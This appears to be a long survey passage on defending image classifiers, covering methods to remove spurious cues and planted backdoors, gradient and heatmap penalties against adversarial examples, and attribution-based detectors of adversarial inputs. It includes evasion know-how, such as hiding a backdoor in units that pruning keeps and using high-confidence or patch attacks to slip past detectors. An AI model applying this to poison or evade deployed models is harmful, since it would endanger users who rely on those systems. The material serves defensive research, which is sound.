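In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) make repair a cycle of finding a cue, locating it in the images, correcting the model and testing it. To locate the cue, they start the LRP backward pass in the hidden layer, giving each unit a relevance equal to its activation times its entry in the concept vector. The resulting heatmap shows only the cue. They use it to make masks for the correction step, and to cut out the cue and paste it onto clean test images.

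In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues planted the words "Clever Hans" in training images of one class of skin lesion. When all the test images contained the words, a ResNet-18 network classified only 35.6% of them correctly. Accuracy was 34.4% after projection and 45.3% after augmentation. Further training with a penalty on the gradient inside the masked area raised it to 75.7%, but accuracy on the original test images fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. On a VGG-16 network, no method achieved more than 32.4% on images with the words. They had retrained only the last layer, and they suspect that this was not enough to overcome the strong signal from the words.

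Heatmaps were a poor guide to whether a repair had worked. On EfficientNet-B0, augmentation raised accuracy on the altered images from 30.2% to 79.4%, yet the share of relevance on the words rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. When Pahde and colleagues used the gradient penalty to remove three natural cues from VGG-16 one after another, the relevance on sticking plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, but accuracy on images with a plaster pasted in rose only from 71.5% to 74.5%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since a pasted plaster can hide part of the lesion.

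Every step of this cycle depends on knowing which images contain the cue. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using the concept vector to score images labelled as clean, which helps find affected images that the first search missed.

### Changing the images instead

Bender and colleagues repair the training data with counterexamples. A generative model alters an image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. Suppose the prediction switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when a watermark becomes more opaque. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the altered image goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". Retraining on many such images weakens the link between the watermark and the label.

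The teacher needs to know the subject but not the cue in advance. Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking the share of counterexamples in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Ordinary validation accuracy would be misleading because the validation images usually contain the same cue as the training images.

A more recent method, DictXAI, takes the cue out of the input before the model processes it. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, write an image as a weighted sum of elements from a fixed dictionary, such as short strokes or small patterns, plus a remainder $d_0$:

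$$x=d_0+\sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

Most of the weights are set to zero. The remainder makes the sum equal the input exactly, so the model's prediction doesn't change. LRP can then divide each pixel's relevance among the elements in proportion to how much each adds to the pixel's value. If a pixel has the value 0.8 and a watermark element supplies 0.6 of it, that element gets three quarters of the pixel's relevance. A user who finds that the model relies on the watermark can subtract that element from the input.

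Schnake and colleagues argue that this stops the cue from re-emerging through other units in the network, which could happen after an edit to one hidden layer. However, any part of a cue that the dictionary can't express stays in the remainder and still reaches the model. An attacker's trigger could easily be something the dictionary can't express.

### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender provide the best comparison so far, using five image datasets with two classes each:

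| Dataset | What the model should use | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | The person's gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

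They divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of class and cue. For every dataset except Follicles, they made one version with two rare groups and another with one. Each rare group made up 1% of the 1,000 available images, with eight for training and two for validation, so a network could score well by relying on the cue. On Squares with two rare groups, the unrepaired network was right on 97.5% of validation images, but its average accuracy over the four groups in a balanced test set was 51.1%, close to guessing.

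They compared five repairs. Of the two that don't use explanations, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. The other three were projection followed by further training, a ClArC variant that penalises the model for responding to changes along $v$, and counterexamples.

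All the methods except the counterexample method require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. The table shows average group accuracy in per cent. Where they could obtain usable labels from SpRAy, the result with those labels follows the slash.

| Dataset (rare groups) | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty along $v$ | Counterexamples |
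|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares (1) | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling (2) | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling (1) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond (2) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
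| Blond (1) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17 (2) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17 (1) | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

With true labels, counterexamples raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 percentage points over the nine rows. The penalty raised it by 14.3 points, projection by 10.6, Group DRO by 6.6 and DFR by 4.2. Projection was the only explanation-based repair that helped on every dataset, and its further training usually took a minute or two. Counterexamples took by far the most time.

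The ranking deserves some caution, because Delzer and Bender both helped to develop the counterexample method. In their tests, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data without the wrong cue. Few defenders will have such a network, although a human expert could do the same job more slowly. DFR was also at a disadvantage, because it usually had only 32 images from the original training set for retraining the last layer, whereas its developers recommend fresh images. The network had often already memorised the 32 images, so it had little left to learn from them.

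Labels were a serious obstacle for the other methods. SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine cases, usually only after Delzer and Bender had picked out the clusters by hand. On Smiling with two rare groups, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only six of them had one. In the five cases with usable labels, using SpRAy labels instead of true ones reduced projection's average gain from 13.9 points to 10.7 and the penalty's from 15.4 to 12.1.

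Bad labels also made it hard to pick the best repaired model. The penalty scored only 57.0% on Smiling with SpRAy labels, but another candidate from the same search would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels. Delzer and Bender did not choose it because the few rare images in the validation set had wrong labels. Even with correct labels, two images per rare group are too few to choose reliably between dozens of settings.

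Average group accuracy also overstates how safe the repairs are, because an attacker who can add a watermark will choose the combination of class and cue on which the model does worst. On Smiling with two rare groups, the unrepaired network misclassified 92.7% of its worst group. The counterexample repair had the lowest worst-group error of the five repairs, but the network still misclassified 48.8% after it.

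### Damage to legitimate features

Projection leaves clean images unchanged only if every legitimate feature is at right angles to $v$. In the earlier layer, where $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the clean average is 1, a zebra's stripes might activate only the first unit. A zebra photograph with activation $(5,0)$ would then have a component of 3 along $v$, so projection would change the activation to $(3.8,\,-1.6)$. This weakens the stripe signal and makes the second unit negative, even though the photograph never contained the cue.

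*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses striped hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing the hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the model needs to tell zebras from horses. A feature can be a wrong cue for one class and good evidence for another, so applying the correction to every image can cause errors even if the direction is measured perfectly.

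Bareeva and colleagues proposed correcting the model only under certain conditions. The model first makes a normal prediction. If it predicts a class associated with a known cue, or if a detector finds the cue in the image, the model repeats the later part of the calculation with the projection switched on. A stricter condition could require a heatmap to show that the cue was relevant to the prediction. In experiments with computer-generated birds and photographs of skin lesions, conditional correction reduced the damage while keeping reliance on the cues low.

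The condition for applying a correction matters more when there is an attacker. A backdoor usually has one target class, so an attacker would find it hard to evade a correction applied to every prediction of that class. A separate cue detector gives the attacker another model to fool, and a condition based on heatmaps can fail whenever the heatmap is wrong.

### Does this also remove planted backdoors?

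Bareeva and colleagues tested this directly by adding a green box to 33% of the training images of one of two bird classes and switching the labels of those images to the other class. The network learned to predict the second class whenever the box appeared. They then repaired it with ordinary and conditional projection. This is good evidence that projection can be used against a trigger, but only one that the defender already knows, because they calculated the direction from pairs of images that were identical except for the box.

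Even with those pairs, the method for calculating the direction made a large difference. Bareeva and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each candidate direction with the actual change in activations when they added the box. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The weights of a linear classifier scored 0.101, while a newer method, which uses the covariance between the activations and the presence of the cue, scored 0.824. With ordinary images from the dataset instead of matched pairs, the scores fell to 0.042 and 0.563.

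These scores indicate roughly how much of the trigger's effect would remain after projection. If the similarity is $s$, projection shortens the shift caused by the trigger to $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of its original length, which is about 57% for a similarity of 0.824, 83% for 0.563 and 99.9% for 0.042. The remaining shift may not affect the prediction much, since the output can be more sensitive to some directions than others, but a defender would need to test this with triggered images.

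Success against ordinary wrong cues is weaker evidence because, as Anders and colleagues point out, such cues influence a model much less than a planted trigger does. Wrong labels can also mislead a defender. In the traffic-sign attack, the poisoned "speed limit" images show stop signs, so comparing them with clean "speed limit" images would give a direction that mixes the yellow square with stop-sign features. Comparing stop signs with and without the square would work better, but the defender would have to know about the square already.

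A buyer with only clean images can't calculate the direction. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, designed a repair for this situation. They assume the buyer has checked the model on a small clean dataset and found nothing wrong with its predictions or heatmaps. The repair preserves the model's behaviour on those images and weakens its other behaviour.

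More precisely, they look for new weights that keep the relevance passing between units close to its original value on the buyer's images, with a penalty $\lambda$ on how strongly the model could respond to each unit. For LRP and similar methods, and with some simplifying assumptions, the solution is to multiply the activation of unit $i$ by

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

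where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the unit's average squared activation on the buyer's images. With $\lambda=0.1$, a unit that responds to horses and has an average of 0.9 keeps 90% of its activation. A unit that responds to copyright tags and has an average of 0.001, because the buyer's images contain no tags, keeps about 1%.

This doesn't work if the same units respond to both horses and tags. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also use principal component analysis to find combinations of units that tend to vary together on clean images, and apply the rule to those combinations. In their tests, the repaired models relied much less on hidden cues and were more accurate on new images that contained them. The cues were correlations in the training data, though, and the tests didn't include a backdoor with switched labels.

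The final rule depends only on how active each unit is on clean images, not on heatmap scores. This makes it very similar to fine-pruning, a defence against backdoors that doesn't use attribution. Fine-pruning removes the units that are least active on clean images and then trains the model a little more on clean data. Either method should weaken a backdoor that depends on separate trigger units, like the one in Gu and colleagues' sign detector. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into units that clean images also use. Pruning combinations of units might still remove some of these backdoors, if the trigger activates those units in a combination that clean images don't, but Linhardt and colleagues didn't test this.

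Both kinds of pruning also weaken legitimate features that are missing from the buyer's images. If the buyer of a traffic-sign model has no photographs of snow-covered signs, the units that recognise such signs will look as suspicious as the units that respond to a trigger.

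## Does training on explanations make a model harder to attack?

A developer who still controls training can add a penalty on the model's explanations to the training loss, instead of repairing the finished model. Some penalties discourage the network from responding to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, such as a copyright tag. Others discourage large gradients everywhere in the image. The evidence is much better for the second kind as a defence against adversarial examples, and a short calculation shows why it might work.

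### Small gradients and small perturbations

The fast gradient sign method shifts every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, each value then adds $\varepsilon$ times the size of its gradient, which is the most it can add within that limit. The whole rise is about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

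The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm of the gradient.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Let $\varepsilon$ be 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The loss rises by about 23.6 if every entry of the gradient has size 0.01, and by about 0.24 if every entry has size 0.0001. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A rise of 0.24 lowers a probability of 95% to about 75%, and a rise of 23.6 lowers it to almost zero.

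Real networks differ by about as much as the two cases in this example. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the gradient's L1 norm for an image transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The norm averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 for images on which an attack failed and 76 for those on which it succeeded. These are correlations, so they don't show that shrinking the gradient makes a network robust. The calculation also assumes that the gradient stays about the same across the whole range of changes the attacker can make.

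### Marking what a network should ignore

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty for cases where a person can say which features are irrelevant. The person supplies a mask $A$, with $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the training loss is

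$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises gradients inside the mask, and the third is a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues tested it by putting a small grey swatch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When they masked the swatches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without swatches.

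They also found a method that doesn't need masks supplied in advance. They trained a network, marked its largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another network with that mask, and repeated the process. On the digits, the first repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the swatches. Someone would still have to decide which networks relied on the right features.

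A random swatch tests whether a model relies on a wrong cue, not whether it resists attack. The first-order calculation suggests that the mask would do little against small perturbations. A 4 by 4 swatch covers 2% of a 28 by 28 image, so even if the penalty reduces every gradient inside the swatch to zero, an attacker can still change the other 98% of the pixels. If an attack could originally raise the loss by 23.6, it could still raise it by about 23.1.

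### Penalising the gradient everywhere

If the mask covers the entire image, the penalty no longer depends on anyone's view of what is relevant. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treats this as a special case of the same approach, in which the developer asks for simple explanations instead of particular ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a penalty of this kind as a defence:

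$$\min_\theta\;\sum_n\Big[L(x_n,y_n;\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x_n,y_n;\theta)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The penalty adds up the squares of the gradient's entries, while the attacker's gain depends on the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm). With $d$ inputs, the L1 norm is never more than $\sqrt d$ times the L2 norm, so shrinking the L2 norm limits the L1 norm. This limit is loose for large images, since the factor is about 388 for 150,528 inputs.

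On small images of digits, house numbers and letters, the penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were larger than those used in adversarial training, but that training used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which is a weak version. Attacks aimed directly at the penalised networks fooled them.

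Ross and Doshi-Velez also showed altered images to eleven people. When an attack had changed a digit to fool an undefended network, people read it as the attacker's intended digit 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.4% for attacks on the penalised network. Some attacks on the penalised network had effectively drawn a different digit, which makes the network's error more excusable, though a test with so few people is weak evidence.

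Gradient penalties then gained a reputation for working poorly on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got much better results on ImageNet with a penalty on the L1 norm:

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

Here $\sigma=0.225$ converts $\varepsilon$ to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. With both weights set to 1, this would equal the first-order estimate of the loss after the worst perturbation. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training with less computation, because it replaces the search for a bad perturbation with one formula.

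They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several white-box attacks and one attack that only queries the model. The table lists accuracy as a percentage and, in the last column, training time per batch of images.

| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon=1/255$ | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | $\varepsilon=4/255$ | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
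| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, even though the network was never trained on perturbed images. It took 63% of the computing time and lowered clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training did. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points.

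The ReLU function seems to be one reason for the earlier failures. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise by gradient descent. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained two otherwise similar convolutional networks with the same penalty, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Under attack, the ReLU network's accuracy was 6.82% and the GELU network's was 30.00%. The ReLU network reached only 16.94% accuracy on clean data, so it had failed to learn the task properly. With adversarial training, the choice of function changed accuracy under attack by only one percentage point.

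### Do readable heatmaps make a network robust?

The saliency map of an ordinary network often looks like noise. In an adversarially trained network it tends to follow the object, and changing an image along the gradient for "horse" adds features people associate with horses. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. They were first noticed as a by-product of robust training, which leaves open whether readable gradients alone would make a network robust.

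Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. For every image $x$ and class $k$, they chose a target direction $g(x,k)$ and minimised

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_k\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\,g(x,k)\big)\Big]$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. The second term depends on the gradient's direction and ignores its length, so the penalty doesn't directly ask for small gradients, though they may shrink as a side effect.

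The simplest target direction points from the image towards an example of class $k$, or towards the average of its training images. The best one came from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model can estimate how to change a noisy image $x_t$ to make it more typical of all images, or more typical of one class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these directions tells a classifier how to make the class more probable:

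$$\nabla\log p(k\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary convolutional network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With gradients aligned to the diffusion model, its accuracy was 55.4% when the attack limited the overall size of the perturbation, compared with 60.8% for a network adversarially trained against that kind of attack. Against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, the figures were 24.0% and 37.6%. Aligning the gradients with the average image of each class instead gave 47.3% accuracy when overall perturbation size was limited, so most of the gain on that test didn't require a diffusion model.

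Alignment beat adversarial training in two settings where adversarial training struggles. For an image transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, alignment scored 61.0% and adversarial training 43.0% under perturbations limited in overall size. On a dataset with only 5,000 training images, alignment scored 66.0% and adversarial training about 46%. Alignment's results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It scored 25.2% under perturbations limited in overall size and 5.5% under perturbations limited in the change to each pixel.

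Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a simpler target on the full ImageNet dataset. They trained the gradient of the class score to match the edges in the photograph, again without restricting the gradient's length. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. These experiments are good evidence that aligned gradients can cause robustness rather than just accompany it. However, an almost identical experiment with edges failed completely, for a reason that is important for training on heatmaps.

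### Adding heatmaps to adversarial training

Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses heatmaps and adversarial examples together. Its loss has four terms:

$$L_{\text{EGAT}}=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ compares each image with an adversarial example made from it, and penalises differences between the predictions and between the Grad-CAM heatmaps.
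- $L_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the heatmap and a reference mask of what matters.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ blends two images of the same class and penalises wrong predictions for the blend. It also asks the heatmap of the blend to match the blended heatmaps, and keeps heatmaps small overall.

Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the reference mask. This removes most of the guidance, because brightness is a poor measure of relevance. If the trigger is a yellow square on a red stop sign, the square is much brighter in greyscale than the red around it, so the mask would steer the network towards the trigger. In one comparison on an unfamiliar dataset, human-made masks raised clean accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8%.

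Chen and colleagues report that adversarial accuracy rose by 37% for 16% more training time per epoch, but they don't name the method they compared against. It is unlikely to be ordinary training, because generating adversarial examples is slow. In the ImageNet experiments above, three-step adversarial training took almost four times as long per batch as ordinary training.

EGAT far outperformed the other methods in the main comparison. On LabelMe, one of eight test sets, it scored 55.7% under attack, while none of the others exceeded 7.3%. But the comparison omits the obvious baseline, standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent. It does include an input-gradient penalty, but on a ResNet-50, which normally uses ReLU, and combining that penalty with ReLU failed on ImageNet.

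The team's tests with parts of the loss removed are a better guide to what the heatmaps contribute. Without the reference-mask term, adversarial accuracy rose on five of the eight test sets, fell on two and stayed the same on one, and the average rose from 56.5% to 58.1%. Without the adversarial term, accuracy on LabelMe fell from 55.7% to 11.3%. Adversarial examples therefore account for most of the robustness, and using reference masks to teach the network where to look may slightly reduce it. The other heatmap penalties stayed in place, so the experiment can't rule out that keeping heatmaps stable under attack helps.

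The attacks were moderately strong. The main one was projected gradient descent with ten steps and a limit of 0.02 per pixel, or about 5/255. The others were the one-step fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it with momentum, and an attack that edits images with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for AutoAttack or for an adaptive attack designed around the heatmap terms.

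Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with both ten-step projected gradient descent and AutoAttack. Projected gradient descent, the weaker attack, overstated accuracy by about two to five points. An error of that size wouldn't erase EGAT's lead on LabelMe, but EGAT's error could be much larger if its extra terms make the gradient misleading.

### Do small gradients hide the weakness?

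A small gradient can also mean that the network is still just as easy to fool, but the gradient gives the attacker poor directions for changing the input. Researchers mistook this effect for robustness in their own defences for years, as the broken ICLR defences showed.

It is easy to produce this effect on purpose. Let $m$ be the margin in a two-class problem, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other. Multiply both scores by a constant $c$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-cm})$, and the size of its slope with respect to $m$ is

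$$\frac{c}{1+e^{cm}}$$

At $m=2$, the slope is about 0.12 for $c=1$ and about $10^{-16}$ for $c=20$. With $c=20$, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss gets almost no signal, and rounding may stop it from moving at all. But multiplying the scores doesn't change any prediction, so every adversarial example that worked before still works. The attacker only has to follow the gradient of $m$ instead.

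Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one, failed in much this way. When Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked distilled networks with the fast gradient sign method, the images often stayed unchanged because the gradients had vanished. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used perturbations made for another network.

The gradient-penalised networks resisted perturbations made for other models but were vulnerable to direct attacks, the opposite of what happens when a network hides its gradients. Evidently the penalty hadn't hidden the gradients, which were still a good guide to the networks' weaknesses. But the success of direct attacks also means the networks weren't very robust.

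The ImageNet results hold up better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for hidden weaknesses in several ways:

- AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients can't stop it.
- Perturbations made for an adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.6%, while a direct attack of the same type reduced it to 54%. If the network's own gradients were useless, borrowed perturbations should have worked better.
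- Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Accuracy fell to zero as the permitted perturbation grew, as it should when an attacker can change the image without limit.

This is convincing evidence that the network is more robust and not just harder to differentiate. The defence adds no separate detector or preprocessing step for an adaptive attack to get around, so a strong general attack is a fairer test of it than of many other defences.

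Measuring gradients only at the original image misses a weakness of the penalty. The penalised and adversarially trained networks had similar gradients on clean photographs, but the penalised network's loss and gradient grew faster as the researchers moved along an attack direction. This fits the table, where the gap to adversarial training widens from 0.4 points at $\varepsilon=1/255$ to 4.5 points at $\varepsilon=4/255$. Adversarial training uses the loss at the perturbed image, which the penalty only extrapolates from the clean one.

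Chen and colleagues state a bound that makes the same point. If the gradient changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, an input change of length $r$ alters the output by at most

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,r+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,r^2$$

A small gradient guarantees little unless $\kappa$ is also small. The EGAT paper argues that its method reduces both. But the bound concerns the network's gradient, while the training stabilises Grad-CAM heatmaps, which are different from that gradient.

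### The right heatmap with the wrong cue

Penalties that dictate where a heatmap may be bright face another difficulty: training can produce the requested heatmap without changing what the network relies on. Let $x_1$ be a genuine feature and $x_2$ the opacity of a watermark, which is either 0 or 1 in every training image. Consider the score

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3x_2^2-2x_2^3$$

The score's slope with respect to the watermark $x_2$ is $6x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero when $x_2$ is 0 or 1, as it is in every training image. A penalty on that slope is therefore zero on all training images, and their saliency maps are blank on the watermark. Yet adding the watermark to an image raises the score by 1.

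Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed this problem in a small network trained with a gradient penalty on two-dimensional data. Its decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant axis near every training point but curved in between. They also proved a version of the problem for Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model for unknown functions. Even if the slope with respect to the cue is zero at every training point, the output can change with the cue unless the whole function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce accuracy on the real task.

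The failed edge experiment on ImageNet is the clearest case in a large network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first trained a network to match its saliency map, made from absolute gradients, to the edges of the photograph. The network learned to do this but wasn't robust. Its gradients flipped sign from pixel to pixel, which the absolute values concealed. Training on the signed gradients instead ruled out that solution and gave the 35.0% reported above.

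A heatmap can also highlight a feature that the model doesn't use. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) made images with one or two crosses and a box whose position indicated the correct answer in the training images but the opposite answer in the test images. They trained one network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so it couldn't learn about the box. The network did well on the test images, but its average heatmap still highlighted the box.

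On these synthetic images, models with better heatmaps were generally more accurate. That link largely disappeared on chest X-rays in which the hospital or the viewing angle was related to the disease. Training with expert-drawn masks improved accuracy on shifted test data and changed the heatmaps, but Viviano and colleagues found no strong correspondence between the accuracy gains and the heatmap changes. They suggest that some causes of poor generalisation may have no particular location in the image.

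The best reply is to test and train the network's behaviour instead of its heatmap. Given a mask $m$ of irrelevant pixels, Heo and colleagues search for the change to those pixels that does most harm, and train the network to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[L(x_n,y_n;\theta)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}L(x_n+\delta\odot m_n,\,y_n;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest permitted change to a pixel. This is adversarial training confined to the mask. In the watermark example, a large enough $\kappa$ would reveal the change in score that the slope did not show. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images where it did worst.

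| Dataset | Wrong cue | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Perturbations in the mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A coloured half of the image | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| Plant leaves | Laboratory background | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty did much worse on these digits than on the ones with grey swatches. The cue was harder because it filled half the image and could be on either side. Perturbations alone also did poorly, because such a large region is hard to search thoroughly. Heo and colleagues showed in a simplified linear model that random perturbations become less effective as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Each irrelevant pixel keeps a small weight, and together these pixels can still outweigh the genuine feature.

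Worst-group accuracy also doesn't reflect a serious drop in accuracy on cancerous skin lesions. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. Using both methods together gave 69.6% on the harmless lesions and 70.4% on the cancerous ones. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original network because it missed fewer cancers.

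### Stickers and triggers

The experiments above used small perturbations or wrong cues that the researchers already knew about, so they are weak evidence about patches and backdoors. The first-order calculation also gives little reason for optimism. In the safer network from the start of this section, every gradient entry has size 0.0001. A patch 64 pixels square contains 12,288 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 1 could raise the loss by about 1.2, five times the rise from the small perturbation. This estimate is only an extrapolation, because a gradient at the clean image gives little information about changes that large.

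A gradient penalty can fail to prevent a backdoor for the same reason it can fail with the watermark. If $x_2$ is the strength of a yellow square that is absent from clean training images and fully present in poisoned ones, the score can be flat near both values of $x_2$ and still change sharply between them. Masking the square and perturbing it during training should work better, but the developer would need to know which images contain the square, and could then just delete them.

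## Can heatmaps tell an adversarial input from an ordinary one?

A defender who can't retrain a model can still check each input as it arrives and reject the suspicious ones. Since 2018, several teams have based such checks on attribution scores. They all expect a perturbation that flips the network's prediction to also disturb the heatmap, even if the image looks normal.

A heatmap-based detector turns the heatmap into one or more numbers and flags the input if they fall outside the normal range. The defender usually sets that range using ordinary images, often to give a false positive rate of 5%.

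### What the detectors measure

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures how widely the attribution scores are spread. The scores come from leave-one-out, a fine-grained form of occlusion that replaces one input value at a time with zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The team summarised the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Most adversarial images had a wider range than ordinary ones. The team conjectures that attacks tend to push an image into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes.

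A short calculation shows why being near the boundary matters. In a two-class problem, let $m$ be the margin between the two scores and $p$ the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dm}=p(1-p)$$

Suppose that covering one input value lowers the margin by 0.1. The probability falls by about 0.024 if $p=0.6$, but by only 0.0001 if $p=0.999$. The spread of the scores therefore partly measures how unsure the network is, so an adversarial example that the network classifies very confidently should escape detection. Yang and colleagues found that this simple version does fail on high-confidence attacks.

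The full method, ML-LOO, also measures the spread of the scores for neurons in the middle layers, which still show signs of uncertainty when the output doesn't. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals combines these measurements. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that ML-LOO detected at three false positive rates. The attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

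| Dataset and network | 1% false positives | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33 | 70 | 92 |
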